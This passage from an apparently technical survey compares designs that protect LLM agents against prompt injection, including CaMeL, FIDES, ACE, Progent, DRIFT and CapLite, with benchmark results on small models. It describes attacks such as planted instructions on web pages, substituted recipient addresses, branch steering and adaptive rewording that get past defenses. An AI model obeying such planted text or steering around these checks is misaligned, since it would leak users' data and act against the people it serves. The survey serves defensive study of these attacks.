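A search of news coverage found no incident blamed on a small planning model. One may still have happened unrecognized, because an outside investigator would have to find out which model planned the task and whether a larger one would have resisted the same injected instructions.

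## Designs that keep the planner away from untrusted text

An attack success rate measures how a model behaved on the attacks someone tried. A developer can also make the planner's reaction to planted text matter much less, either by keeping the text away from the planner or by using code to limit what the planner can do after reading it. The evidence for such a design is an argument about the software, which applies to any planner model and to attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the argument holds only while its assumptions are true, and only for the harms it addresses.

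### Least privilege and information-flow control

These designs rest on two older ideas from computer security. The first is *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. For example, a component that only reads web pages should not have a mail tool. This rule alone cannot protect the supplier assistant, because its job includes sending mail.

*Information-flow control* also restricts what may influence an action. Software attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it, and passes the label on to anything computed from that value. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. If a new value depends on x and y, it is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

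readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

In the supplier example, the labels might look like this:

| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| A supplier's web page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The supply contract | Trusted | The manager and Maria |
| A text based on the page and the contract | Untrusted | The manager and Maria |

Code then checks each tool call against two rules. The first allows an action with real effects only if the decision to take it, and any argument that needs to be trusted, came from trusted data. The second allows a tool to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the first rule to actions such as payments and lets tools that send data satisfy either rule.

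If the planner has read the supplier's page, its context is untrusted. Making a payment would then fail the first rule, and emailing the contract to an outside address would fail both. Emailing the contract to Maria would pass the second rule, even if the planted text had caused it. The second rule therefore limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent the injection.

### The dual-LLM pattern

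Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant's work between two models. A privileged planner reads the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined reader processes untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs between them, storing untrusted text in variables and showing the planner only the variables' names.

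For the supplier task, the planner would request three searches, and the controller would store the pages as $VAR1, $VAR2 and $VAR3. The planner would ask the reader to compare them, and the controller would store the answer as $VAR4. The planner would then request an email to Maria containing $VAR4. The planted instruction would reach only the reader, which cannot open the contract or send email. The large model that writes the comparison can be the reader if it has no tools.

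In this design, planted text cannot choose the tool calls as long as the user's request is clean and the controller never leaks untrusted text to the planner. Willison warned that one such leak would waste the whole effort, and called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and gives users a worse experience. Even without a leak, the reader model can still write a false comparison or address people directly, for instance by asking Maria to paste confidential figures into a website.

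Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap, which Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says his address is in the meeting notes. The reader model has to extract the address, so anyone who can plant text in the notes may be able to substitute another one. The planner then sends the document without seeing the address.

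An address is an *authority argument*, the part of an action that determines whom or what it affects. An attacker who controls this argument can redirect the action without changing the plan. The supplier assistant avoids this problem if it takes Maria's address from the company directory, but not if the manager asks it to write to the contact listed on the supplier's page.

### Plan-then-execute

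*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any results. It may later use the results to fill in arguments it left blank, but it cannot add or replace a call. The supplier assistant would plan three searches, one comparison and one email to Maria. The planted instruction could not add a second email, but it could rewrite the body of the first and influence any other argument left blank, so the plan should fix the recipient from the start.

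Some requests depend on details in text that the planner is not allowed to read. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a defense that compares an agent's actions with what an isolated planner expects. From the request "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can tell that a payment should follow, but the paper acknowledges that the planner cannot verify the amount or the payee.

A stricter pattern, map-reduce, gives each document to a separate model and lets only harmless kinds of output through, such as a number that code has checked. If each model read one supplier's document and returned only a price and a delivery time, a dishonest supplier could not change a competitor's figures. It could misstate its own, but it could have done that anyway by publishing false ones. However, the comparison would lose all other information, such as a description of the material.

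### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, released in 2025, combines the two models with a form of information-flow control. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calling the tools and the reader as needed. For the supplier task, the program might be:

```
pages = [search(name) for name in suppliers]
summary = reader("Compare these suppliers", pages)
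send_mail(to=directory("Maria"), body=summary)
```

The interpreter tags every value with capabilities, which record its sources and permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies as Python functions that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls a tool. Here, `summary` is untrusted because it depends on web pages. A policy could allow it in the body of an email but not in the `to` field. If the program tried to send mail to an address from a web page, the interpreter could block the call or ask the manager.

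*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports this approach mathematically. It models CaMeL-style agents in a small formal language and proves a noninterference theorem, which limits how restricted data can affect the results an outsider sees. In its example, an address that the reader extracts from an e-mail keeps its untrusted label.

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that every tool call comes from a plan based only on trusted information. It also blocks forbidden flows of data if someone has written the right policies. Both protections assume that the user's request and the tools are trustworthy, and neither ensures that a summary of untrusted text is true.

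CaMeL's developers wrote in 2025 that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" but does not fully solve prompt injection. Users have to specify and maintain policies, and people who see too many approval requests start accepting all of them. Kolluri and colleagues also report that CaMeL and similar defenses reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

It is also unclear which leaks should count as breaking a guarantee. Any search for packaging suppliers reveals that the company is buying packaging, even without an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares an agent with a reference agent. The agent is secure if an injection lets an attacker learn only what the reference agent would also reveal about the user's data.

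### When one protected agent directs another

An orchestrator that calls other agents can break CaMeL's guarantee even if every agent uses CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address.

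The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the orchestrator as its user. The planted instruction therefore reached that agent's planner as trusted input, and the planner added the e-mail.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If an agent can call both an untrusted tool and a second agent, some user request will lead it to call the tool and then give the second agent an instruction that depends on the result. The second agent's plan then depends on untrusted text. The same can happen when the subordinate agent has the untrusted tool, because its parent can call it once and use the untrusted result in the instruction for a second call. The proof assumes that users can make such requests, which most useful systems would allow.

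Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving planner sees the message but not the contents of the variables, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. For example, a supplier assistant could send "Condense the attached document" as the message and the document itself as a variable. If the receiving model has tools, it must also be divided into a planner and a reader.

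The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each suite's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. Five models each faced 949 attacked tasks. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents crossed from one agent to another in the way the proof describes. The 0.2% probably understates this weakness, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit it.

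On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks for several agents, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate on 112 tasks by an average of 21.6 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. The losses were 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and 0.85 points for GPT-5.5, the two strongest models.

### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, calls the planner again after each step. When a tool returns text with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES hides the text in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated reader answer a question about it. The planner can also inspect the variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and code may then block its later actions.

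FIDES can also force the reader to answer yes or no, or to choose from a short list. A developer may decide to let the planner act on such an answer, because an answer this limited can't carry an instruction. For example, the assistant could find out whether a supplier offers recycled cardboard. The supplier's page might still cause a wrong answer, but it could not pass the planner an instruction to send the contract.

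The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of confidential data but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent opened a supplier's page only when the current contract was expensive, a visit would reveal that the contract was expensive. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read private data.

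Researchers tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo's pairs of user and injection tasks, with GPT-4o as both planner and reader. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections, FIDES without its policy checks allowed 21, and FIDES with them allowed none. These counts exclude cases the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored. They had also labeled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. The result confirms that the rules work when the labels are right, but developers of real systems have no list of the places where an attack could appear.

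The next table shows the share of user tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks made the ordinary agent much less useful in three suites, because reading any untrusted text blocked most of its later actions. Hiding the text in variables restored some of that usefulness. In the Travel suite, however, most tools remained available after the agent had read untrusted text, so the variables only made the work harder. A better model handled the variables more easily. With o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of Travel tasks instead of 41%.

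### ACE

CaMeL and FIDES trust tool descriptions, which outsiders may also write. *ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues (NDSS security symposium, 2026), showed how dangerous this can be by attacking IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates apps from one another. In one attack, a user asked two transport apps for a fare. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out its competitor, and the planner followed it. In another attack, the app's output included a claim that criminals were using all fare calculators to distribute drugs, and the system stopped before consulting the competitor.

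ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, prevents this by planning before it looks at any installed app:

1. An abstract planner reads the user's request, invents generic tools such as "page reader" and "mail sender", and writes a program that uses them.
2. A second model matches the generic tools to installed apps. It judges each pair separately, so one app's description can't argue against another app.
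3. Code checks the complete plan for forbidden flows of data, such as financial records going to an app without clearance for them.
4. Each app runs in its own isolated environment with only the permissions and data it needs.

Neither an app's description nor its output can change the order or logic of the plan. But a malicious app can still get into the plan if its description fits, and then return false data. The user must also state how sensitive each request is. Li and colleagues give no formal guarantee that their privacy checks catch every leak, because Python's behavior is too complex to analyze fully.

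None of the planted instructions in InjecAgent, an older benchmark of 1,054 attacks, caused ACE to run the attacker's app with any model tested. ACE called the app the user needed in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o, but in 60.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60.2% with Qwen-2.5-72B. The apps were simple simulations, and the evaluation didn't measure whether their answers were correct. In 2,000 trials on a second benchmark, ACE ran an attacker's app three times, each time because the app suited the user's request.

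### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent often has to read something before it can choose its next step. If the manager asks the assistant to do whatever Maria's latest e-mail requests, the planner cannot write the plan without reading the e-mail. Strict separation makes such tasks impossible, and people often want an assistant to do them.

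Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by whether a single sequence of calls would work whatever the tools returned. By their percentages, no single sequence would work for about 20 tasks, with the share ranging from 5% in Workspace to more than 40% in Banking and Slack. The same is probably true of many questions Orchestrator-8B answers, because one article may determine what to search for next.

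One response is to give the planner a little information in a safe form. Willison's original proposal let the reader choose from a fixed set of categories, and FIDES allows yes-or-no answers. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies the same idea to tasks such as fixing software bugs. Under strict separation, the planner could not read the list of reported bugs. Restricted data types let it learn some facts about a bug without reading text that might contain an instruction. This works when the developer knows which facts the planner will need, but a yes-or-no answer cannot convey an unexpected request from Maria.

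A planner can also prepare for every likely outcome in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical screen, where each click normally depends on what the agent sees. The planner writes a complete program before seeing anything. At each branch, a vision model describes what is on the screen, a second model checks the description against an expected condition, and the program follows the matching instructions.

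These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Roughly half of their steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. A task counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so a user who cannot tell which attempt worked would benefit less.

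Long plans also give attackers more branches to exploit. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. The attacker cannot add an action but can deceive the reader so that the program takes a harmful path it already contains. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. A plan for the supplier assistant that included "if the supplier has new bank details, update our records" would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

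The remaining option is to ask the user for approval. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to designs like FIDES because they measured what a protected agent could do without approvals against an unprotected agent that acted freely. In practice, many products make people approve every consequential action. Under that rule, an ordinary agent running o3-mini completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%.

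Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a source. If an e-mail contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, this reduced approvals across the benchmark from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

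Endorsement makes the user responsible for deciding which text to trust. If an attacker added one of the ten jobs in the e-mail, a user who skims the list and endorses it will turn that job into a trusted instruction. The tests assumed that people approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, so they do not measure how often this would happen.

### Which role should get the weak model

If the planner never reads untrusted text, instructions planted on a supplier's page cannot mislead it, even if it would have obeyed them. Evidence conflicts on whether small models obey planted text more often than larger ones, but with this design the question matters only for the model that reads the untrusted text. The main risk of using a small planner is then that it plans badly.

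Many planning mistakes only leave the user's task unfinished. The program may omit a step or fail to run, as happened in up to 68% of episodes when Xu and colleagues tested CaMeL with small models. In FIDES, a planner that reads a variable unnecessarily can block its own later actions.

Information-flow control prevents outsiders from deciding what the agent does, but the planner can still make other harmful mistakes on its own. For example, it might misread the request and send the comparison to all three suppliers. The first flow rule would not stop this, because the decision came from trusted input, and neither would the second if the comparison contained only public information.

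The supplier assistant has a weak planner and, if the large model writes the comparison, a strong reader. CaMeL's developers suggest the reverse. According to the passage Willison quotes, a smaller model could serve as the reader because extracting information is probably easier than planning and writing code. This model could also run on the user's own machine, so the company hosting the planner would never see private documents.

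Both arrangements give the same protection against planted actions, provided that code enforces the separation and the policies. They differ in what else goes wrong:

- A weak planner loses more tasks and makes more mistakes of its own. A strong reader is more likely to notice a forged record or an implausible price.
- A strong planner writes better programs and anticipates more outcomes. A weak reader is more likely to return false values, which can then appear in the answer or decide which branch the program takes.

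In Wang and Mannby's experiments, Claude Opus 5 accepted far more forgeries when a cheaper model read the files for it, which suggests that the second problem can be serious. Their agents did not separate planning from reading, so the results do not show how often this would happen in CaMeL.

Lower cost, the usual reason for choosing a small orchestrator, matters less in CaMeL. The planner reads only the request and the tool descriptions, and it runs only once if its program works the first time. Most of the text goes to the reader, so a large model is much more affordable as the planner. If the supplier task is always the same three searches and one email, a small planner may be good enough, and the money is better spent on the reader. For varied or complicated requests, a stronger planner is probably worth the money.

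Direct evidence for this choice is scarce. Costa, Kolluri, Peters-Gill, Xu and their colleagues all used the same model as planner and reader in each test. Stronger models usually lost less utility to the added restrictions, but these tests can't show whether that was because they planned better or read better.

ACE comes closest to testing a mix of models, although both models had planning roles. Li and colleagues combined GPT-4o with o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model. The running times suggest that GPT-4o wrote the abstract plans and o3-mini matched them to the installed apps. On questions about a small database, the mixed system answered 66.7% correctly, compared with 81.0% for GPT-4o in both roles. These percentages fit a set of 21 questions, so the difference would be three questions. On InjecAgent, the mixed system scored slightly higher, at 85.3% against 83.6%, and again no planted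 instruction succeeded.

Orchestrator-8B would not fit easily into any of these designs. It was trained to read each result before choosing the next call, whereas CaMeL and ACE require a complete program in advance. FIDES is a closer match because its planner still chooses one step at a time, but Orchestrator-8B would have to choose many of those steps from variable names without seeing the text they stand for.

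## Tests of enforced defenses on small models

CaMeL keeps planted text away from the planner, but it depends on the planner to write a working program. Other defenses need a list of permissions, or a plan with the expected values filled in. The program, list and plan are all *security artifacts*, which a model writes and code then enforces. Even perfect enforcement can fail to protect anyone if the model wrote the artifact incorrectly.

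Xu and colleagues tested whether small models can write such artifacts. They ran four published defenses and one of their own on the same 15 mostly small open models they had tested without a defense. Each model again faced 929 attacked AgentDojo episodes. A single model filled every role in a defense, so the model that wrote the rules also read the untrusted text. The original tests of the four published defenses mainly used large hosted models.

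### What the model has to write

CaMeL's artifact is a program. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead use a list of permissions that changes during the task:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a model turns the user's request into rules that name the permitted tools and limit their arguments.
2. Code checks every call the agent proposes and blocks any call that no rule permits.
3. After a call, the model decides whether the rules need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result, but it does see the result when it writes the new rules.
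4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones. New rules that permit nothing extra take effect at once, and any others need approval.

For the supplier task, the first rules might permit only web searches and company directory lookups. Once the directory returned Maria's address, the model could add permission to send mail to that address. If it permitted mail to anyone, the code would let the contract go out. An attacker also gets another chance whenever the model rewrites the rules, because by then it may have read the planted text. The approval step guards against this, but Shi and colleagues approved every request automatically in their main tests to simulate a careless user.

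*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model draw up a graph of tool calls before it reads any results. Each call lists the earlier calls it depends on, and the model marks any argument it cannot fill in yet as unknown. The agent then works through the graph in order, filling in the unknown arguments from the results. Any calls it adds must be read-only, so the supplier assistant could open another page but not send a second e-mail.

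Planted text might still change the recipient of the e-mail already in the graph. IPIGuard tries to prevent this by prompting the model to write any instruction it finds in the results as a new call. The software reports that this call succeeded without running it, so that the model treats the instruction as finished and returns to the user's task.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a plan. A model writes the shortest sequence of tool calls it expects to need, with a checklist of values for their arguments, and code compares each call with this plan. A call outside the plan goes through if it only reads data. If it changes data or contacts someone, a model judges whether it fits the user's request, and approved calls are added to the plan. The model also screens every tool result for instructions that conflict with the request, and code masks those instructions before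 they enter the agent's memory.

DRIFT measures the effect of each part of its defense, using GPT-4o-mini. A fixed plan cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.1%, but also cut benign utility from 63.6% to 43.2%. Letting a model approve departures from the plan raised benign utility to 58.5% and the attack success rate to 5.4%. Adding the screen then lowered the attack success rate to 1.4%.

### Failing open and failing closed

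A component *fails open* if its mistakes let attacks through, and *fails closed* if its mistakes block or lose the task. Xu and colleagues found that the type of artifact largely determined whether a component failed open or closed. The next table gives total attacks and average utility over the 15 models. The last row is CapLite, their own design.

| Defense | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Models with no successful attack | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Tokens per episode |
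|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 0 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 1 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 2 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 4 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 12 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 15 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Utility can be higher under attack than without one because Workspace tasks make up more of the attacked pairs than of the user tasks.

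In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the artifact defines what the agent may do, and all three failed open. Attacks succeeded 71% less often with Progent than with no defense, 81% less often with IPIGuard and 91% less often with DRIFT, but none of the three made small models safe in general. Progent's rules were also too strict. They blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls (calls that change or send something) that the agent attempted under attack, depending on the model, and benign utility fell by almost 16 points.

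Several of the perfect scores are weak evidence of a useful defense. DRIFT stopped every attack on four models, but those models completed only 4.7% to 9.5% of user tasks under attack. One of them, LFM2.5-2.6B, had completed 68.3% with no defense. Progent's only perfect score came on Gemma-4-E2B, which had carried out only six attacks with no defense.

One model, Llama-3.1-8B, carried out more attacks with two of the defenses than with none. It carried out 33 with no defense, 38 with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard. Xu and colleagues do not explain the increase. IPIGuard's decoy may be part of the reason, since it has the model write out the attacker's call and relies on the model to keep that call separate from the planned ones, and a small model might mix them up.

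CaMeL's artifact is the program that runs, and CaMeL failed closed. It let 20 attacks through, 17 of them on LFM2.5-2.6B. But on eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of episodes ended without a runnable program. The share was 68% on Granite-4.2-8B, because the model returned no code. CaMeL gives the model up to ten chances to repair a faulty program, which explains much of its overhead. In one Slack task with no attack, CaMeL called Qwen3-1.7B 30 times without using a tool.

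CaMeL's low count is also partly due to rules that no small model wrote. Its developers wrote data-flow policies for each of the four suites, and the interpreter applied them to every program. Progent relied on the small model to set all its limits on recipients and amounts. When Shi and colleagues had a person review the rules that GPT-4o wrote for Progent, no attack succeeded. The comparison between CaMeL and Progent therefore reflects who wrote the rules as well as what kind of output the model produced.

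Two other groups have tested Progent with open models that wrote their own rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. With Progent, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a 26B Gemma-4 model on the Banking suite. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6% of 288 attacked runs, and benign utility fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. In both tests, as in Xu and colleagues', far fewer attacks succeeded with Progent, but some still did, and the models completed substantially fewer tasks.

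Narisetty and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack that described the harmful action as a routine step someone had already authorized, in the hope that the model would add it to the rules. The attack succeeded in 2.6% of runs, less often than the standard one. The researchers warn that the milder wording may have persuaded the agent less often, so the result is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a skilled attacker.

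### Rules written by larger models

Within the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families, larger models admitted more attacks under Progent and IPIGuard. For Progent the count rose from 28 at 1.7B to 132 at 32B in Qwen3, and from 0 to 118 in Gemma-4. That does not mean that larger models wrote worse rules, because the same models also carried out more attacks when they had no defense. It helps to compare the two counts:

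| Model | Attacks with no defense | Attacks with Progent | Progent's count as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 115 | 37 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 181 | 40 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 278 | 132 | 47% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows no steady improvement or decline, so the larger models' rules seem to have let through a similar share of a growing number of attacks.

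Xu and colleagues found no significant link between general capability and any kind of artifact failure across all 15 models, though a sample this small could easily have missed a moderate one. CaMeL's programs did improve with model size in the Gemma-4 family, where the share of episodes without a runnable program fell from 22.9% to 3.3%. A somewhat larger model may therefore be worth using if it has to write code, but these results give no reason to expect it to write safer permissions.

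### CapLite

In CapLite, no model decides what the agent may do. Code derives the rules from the tools' descriptions and takes the permitted values from the user's request. Suppose the manager's request includes the addresses of the three suppliers' pages and Maria's e-mail address. CapLite would then work as follows:

1. Code sorts the tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. *Get* and *search* mark tools that read, while *send* and *pay* mark tools that write. For a writing tool, every argument counts as an authority argument unless its description marks it as free text, a date or time, or a fixed setting.
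2. The Planner sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It commits to one write, an e-mail to Maria whose body it leaves open. Nothing later in the process can add, remove or reorder writes.
3. The Reader opens the suppliers' pages, using at most ten calls to reading tools. The planted instruction reaches the model here. It might get the Reader to open the supply contract, but the Reader cannot send mail.
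4. The Binder fills in open arguments by choosing from a numbered list of values that code has extracted from the results. For an authority argument, the list contains only values that also appear in the request. The Binder can reject them all or ask the user, but it cannot write a value itself.
5. The Composer writes the text of the e-mail.
6. The Mediator, which is ordinary code, checks that each authority argument exactly equals a value in the request. A request that mentions 100 does not permit a payment of 1.

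A final model call, the Reporter, then writes the answer for the manager.

The contract cannot go to the attacker's address, because the plan contains no such e-mail and the user's request does not include the address. This holds even if the small model obeys every planted instruction it reads. Xu and colleagues call this guarantee *write integrity*, meaning that planted text cannot add a write and no write can use a recipient, amount, object or destination that the user did not state or confirm. A separate program checked the logs of 25,452 CapLite episodes and found no violations.

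The same rules make CapLite inflexible. If the manager wrote only "Maria", her address would appear only in the directory, and CapLite would have to ask for confirmation. It would also refuse to open a URL from a search result, because fetching a URL chosen by an attacker can leak data. An assistant that has to find new suppliers could therefore use only what the search tool itself returned.

CapLite could also stop a weak orchestrator from calling a larger model. It blocks any tool whose verbs are not on its lists, and the lists do not include *ask* or *summarize*, which a developer might well use to name such a call. The developer would have to classify these tools by hand. AgentDojo has no such tools, so the tests did not cover them.

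### What produces the zero

CapLite let through none of the 13,935 standard attacks. Xu and colleagues also tried three other attacks on some or all of eight models. One named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use, and none of its 7,432 attempts succeeded. Another told the agent to fetch an attacker's web address, which worked in 85 of 168 episodes without a defense and in none with CapLite. The third planted a record, such as a file or an invitation, that matched the user's description of the record to change. It succeeded in 49 of 104 episodes without a defense, 32 with Progent, 43 with IPIGuard, 2 with CaMeL and none with CapLite.

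The researchers then removed or changed one part of CapLite at a time and repeated the standard attack on the eight models:

| Version | Successful attacks (of 7,432) | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1,258 | 47.2% | 37.4% |
| Complete CapLite | 0 | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| No Mediator | 106 | 31.2% | 29.6% |
| Planner may add writes after reading | 53 | 27.7% | 27.0% |
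| Binder may write its own values | 0 | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| No Reporter | 0 | 12.5% | 11.0% |

Removing the Mediator also removes the filter on the Binder's list, so values from untrusted text can become recipients or amounts. Even without the Mediator, fixing the writes in advance reduced successful attacks by 92% compared with no defense. The exact match alone is not enough either if the Planner can add writes later, because some attackers' goals need only values the user has already mentioned. Restricting the Binder to a list adds no measured security, since the Mediator checks the Binder's choices anyway, but it slightly improves utility.

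The guarantee follows from the design, so testing thousands more attacks of the same kind would add little evidence. The more important questions are which harms the guarantee doesn't cover and how much useful work the agent can still do.

### What CapLite leaves open

The largest gap is in the text of messages. The supplier's page could still cause the assistant to send Maria a biased comparison, a malicious link or details from the contract. CapLite also does not try to stop attacks that only ask for a sentence in the agent's final answer, and the attack counts exclude these attacks. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the agent repeated the planted sentence.

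Attacks on a related defense show that this gap matters in practice. The defense in *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also checks where sensitive arguments come from. The researchers examined all 51 standard attacks that got past it on two benchmarks. In 23 cases the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, and in 21 it was in content sent to a recipient the user had chosen, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague. In the paper's phishing example, the agent sent the link in an extra message before the one the user wanted. CapLite would have prevented the extra message, but not the same link inside the requested one.

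Planted text can also influence dates and times. Xu and colleagues had a language model label the 79 arguments of AgentDojo's write tools, then compared its labels with CapLite's classification. Of the arguments the model labeled as authority arguments, CapLite treated 17 as times or settings, including the dates of payments and reservations. An attacker might be able to delay a payment without changing its recipient or amount.

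With CapLite, average utility under attack was much lower, at 29.0% compared with 50.2% for the undefended agents. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the Planner had committed the wrong writes or left one out. Another 38% ran to the end without being stopped but did not complete the task. Only 8% failed mainly because CapLite asked for a confirmation, which the tests never gave, so a test user who gave confirmations would not close most of the gap.

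The averages hide large differences between models. The table below gives the number of successful attacks out of 929, followed by utility under attack, for Qwen3-8B (the starting model for Orchestrator-8B) and the similar-sized Qwen3.5-9B.

| Defense | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 181 / 36.1% | 114 / 84.4% |
| Progent | 40 / 33.7% | 74 / 72.6% |
| IPIGuard | 54 / 27.7% | 6 / 36.4% |
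| DRIFT | 21 / 51.0% | 12 / 73.6% |
| CaMeL | 1 / 24.6% | 0 / 36.5% |
| CapLite | 0 / 31.7% | 0 / 33.2% |

CapLite stopped every attack on Qwen3-8B and reduced its utility by about four points, but it reduced the utility of the more capable Qwen3.5-9B by 51 points. With DRIFT, Qwen3.5-9B completed more than twice as many tasks as with CapLite and carried out 12 attacks. A rate of 12 in 929 might be acceptable for an assistant that only drafts text, but probably not for one that makes payments. DRIFT's results may slightly overstate its performance, because Xu and colleagues let its model calls produce up to 8,192 tokens, while the other defenses had a limit of 2,048.

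Those 12 attacks came from fixed texts, and an attacker who adapts could do better against DRIFT. Ma and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites an attack to get past a given defense. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, the success rate of attacks against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. CapLite's guarantee should hold up better, because rewording an attack cannot add a write to CapLite's plan.

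CapLite's designers produced all of its results, using AgentDojo. They label Workspace, the largest suite, as the one they used for development. CapLite may work less well on other developers' tasks. Ma and colleagues used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 more open-ended tasks, and found that only 22 of the requests state the action and every value it needs. When they accepted sensitive values only from the request, GPT-4o-mini completed 11 of the 60 tasks, compared with 28 without a defense. CaMeL completed none with any of four larger or hosted models. CapLite requires an exact match to the request and fixes writes in advance, so it would probably fail many of these tasks too.

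### Giving the rules to a stronger model

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the small model wrote the rules and did the rest of the task. A developer could instead have a stronger model write the rules from the clean request and leave the rest to the small one. Ma and colleagues came close to testing this with ROPE, in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote default rules once from the tool descriptions and the researchers reviewed them. For each task, a model called the router reads the request and other trusted information, then loosens or tightens the defaults. For example, it might accept an address from an authenticated e-mail if the user named the sender.

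They tried four routers with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, on AgentDyn's 60 user tasks and 560 attacked runs:

| Router | Rules loosened | Rules tightened | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 16 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 13 | 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 9 | 1.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67 | 16 | 5.8% |

With Opus as the router, the agent completed 22 of the 60 tasks when there was no attack. With the cheaper routers, it completed 12 to 14. With the default rules and no router, it completed 15, slightly more than with the cheaper routers, and no attacks succeeded.

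Opus clearly wrote the best rules, but it may have been helped by having also written the defaults that the routers were adjusting. General ability did not predict the order of the other models. Gemini-3-Flash is much newer than GPT-4o-mini but loosened four times as many rules.

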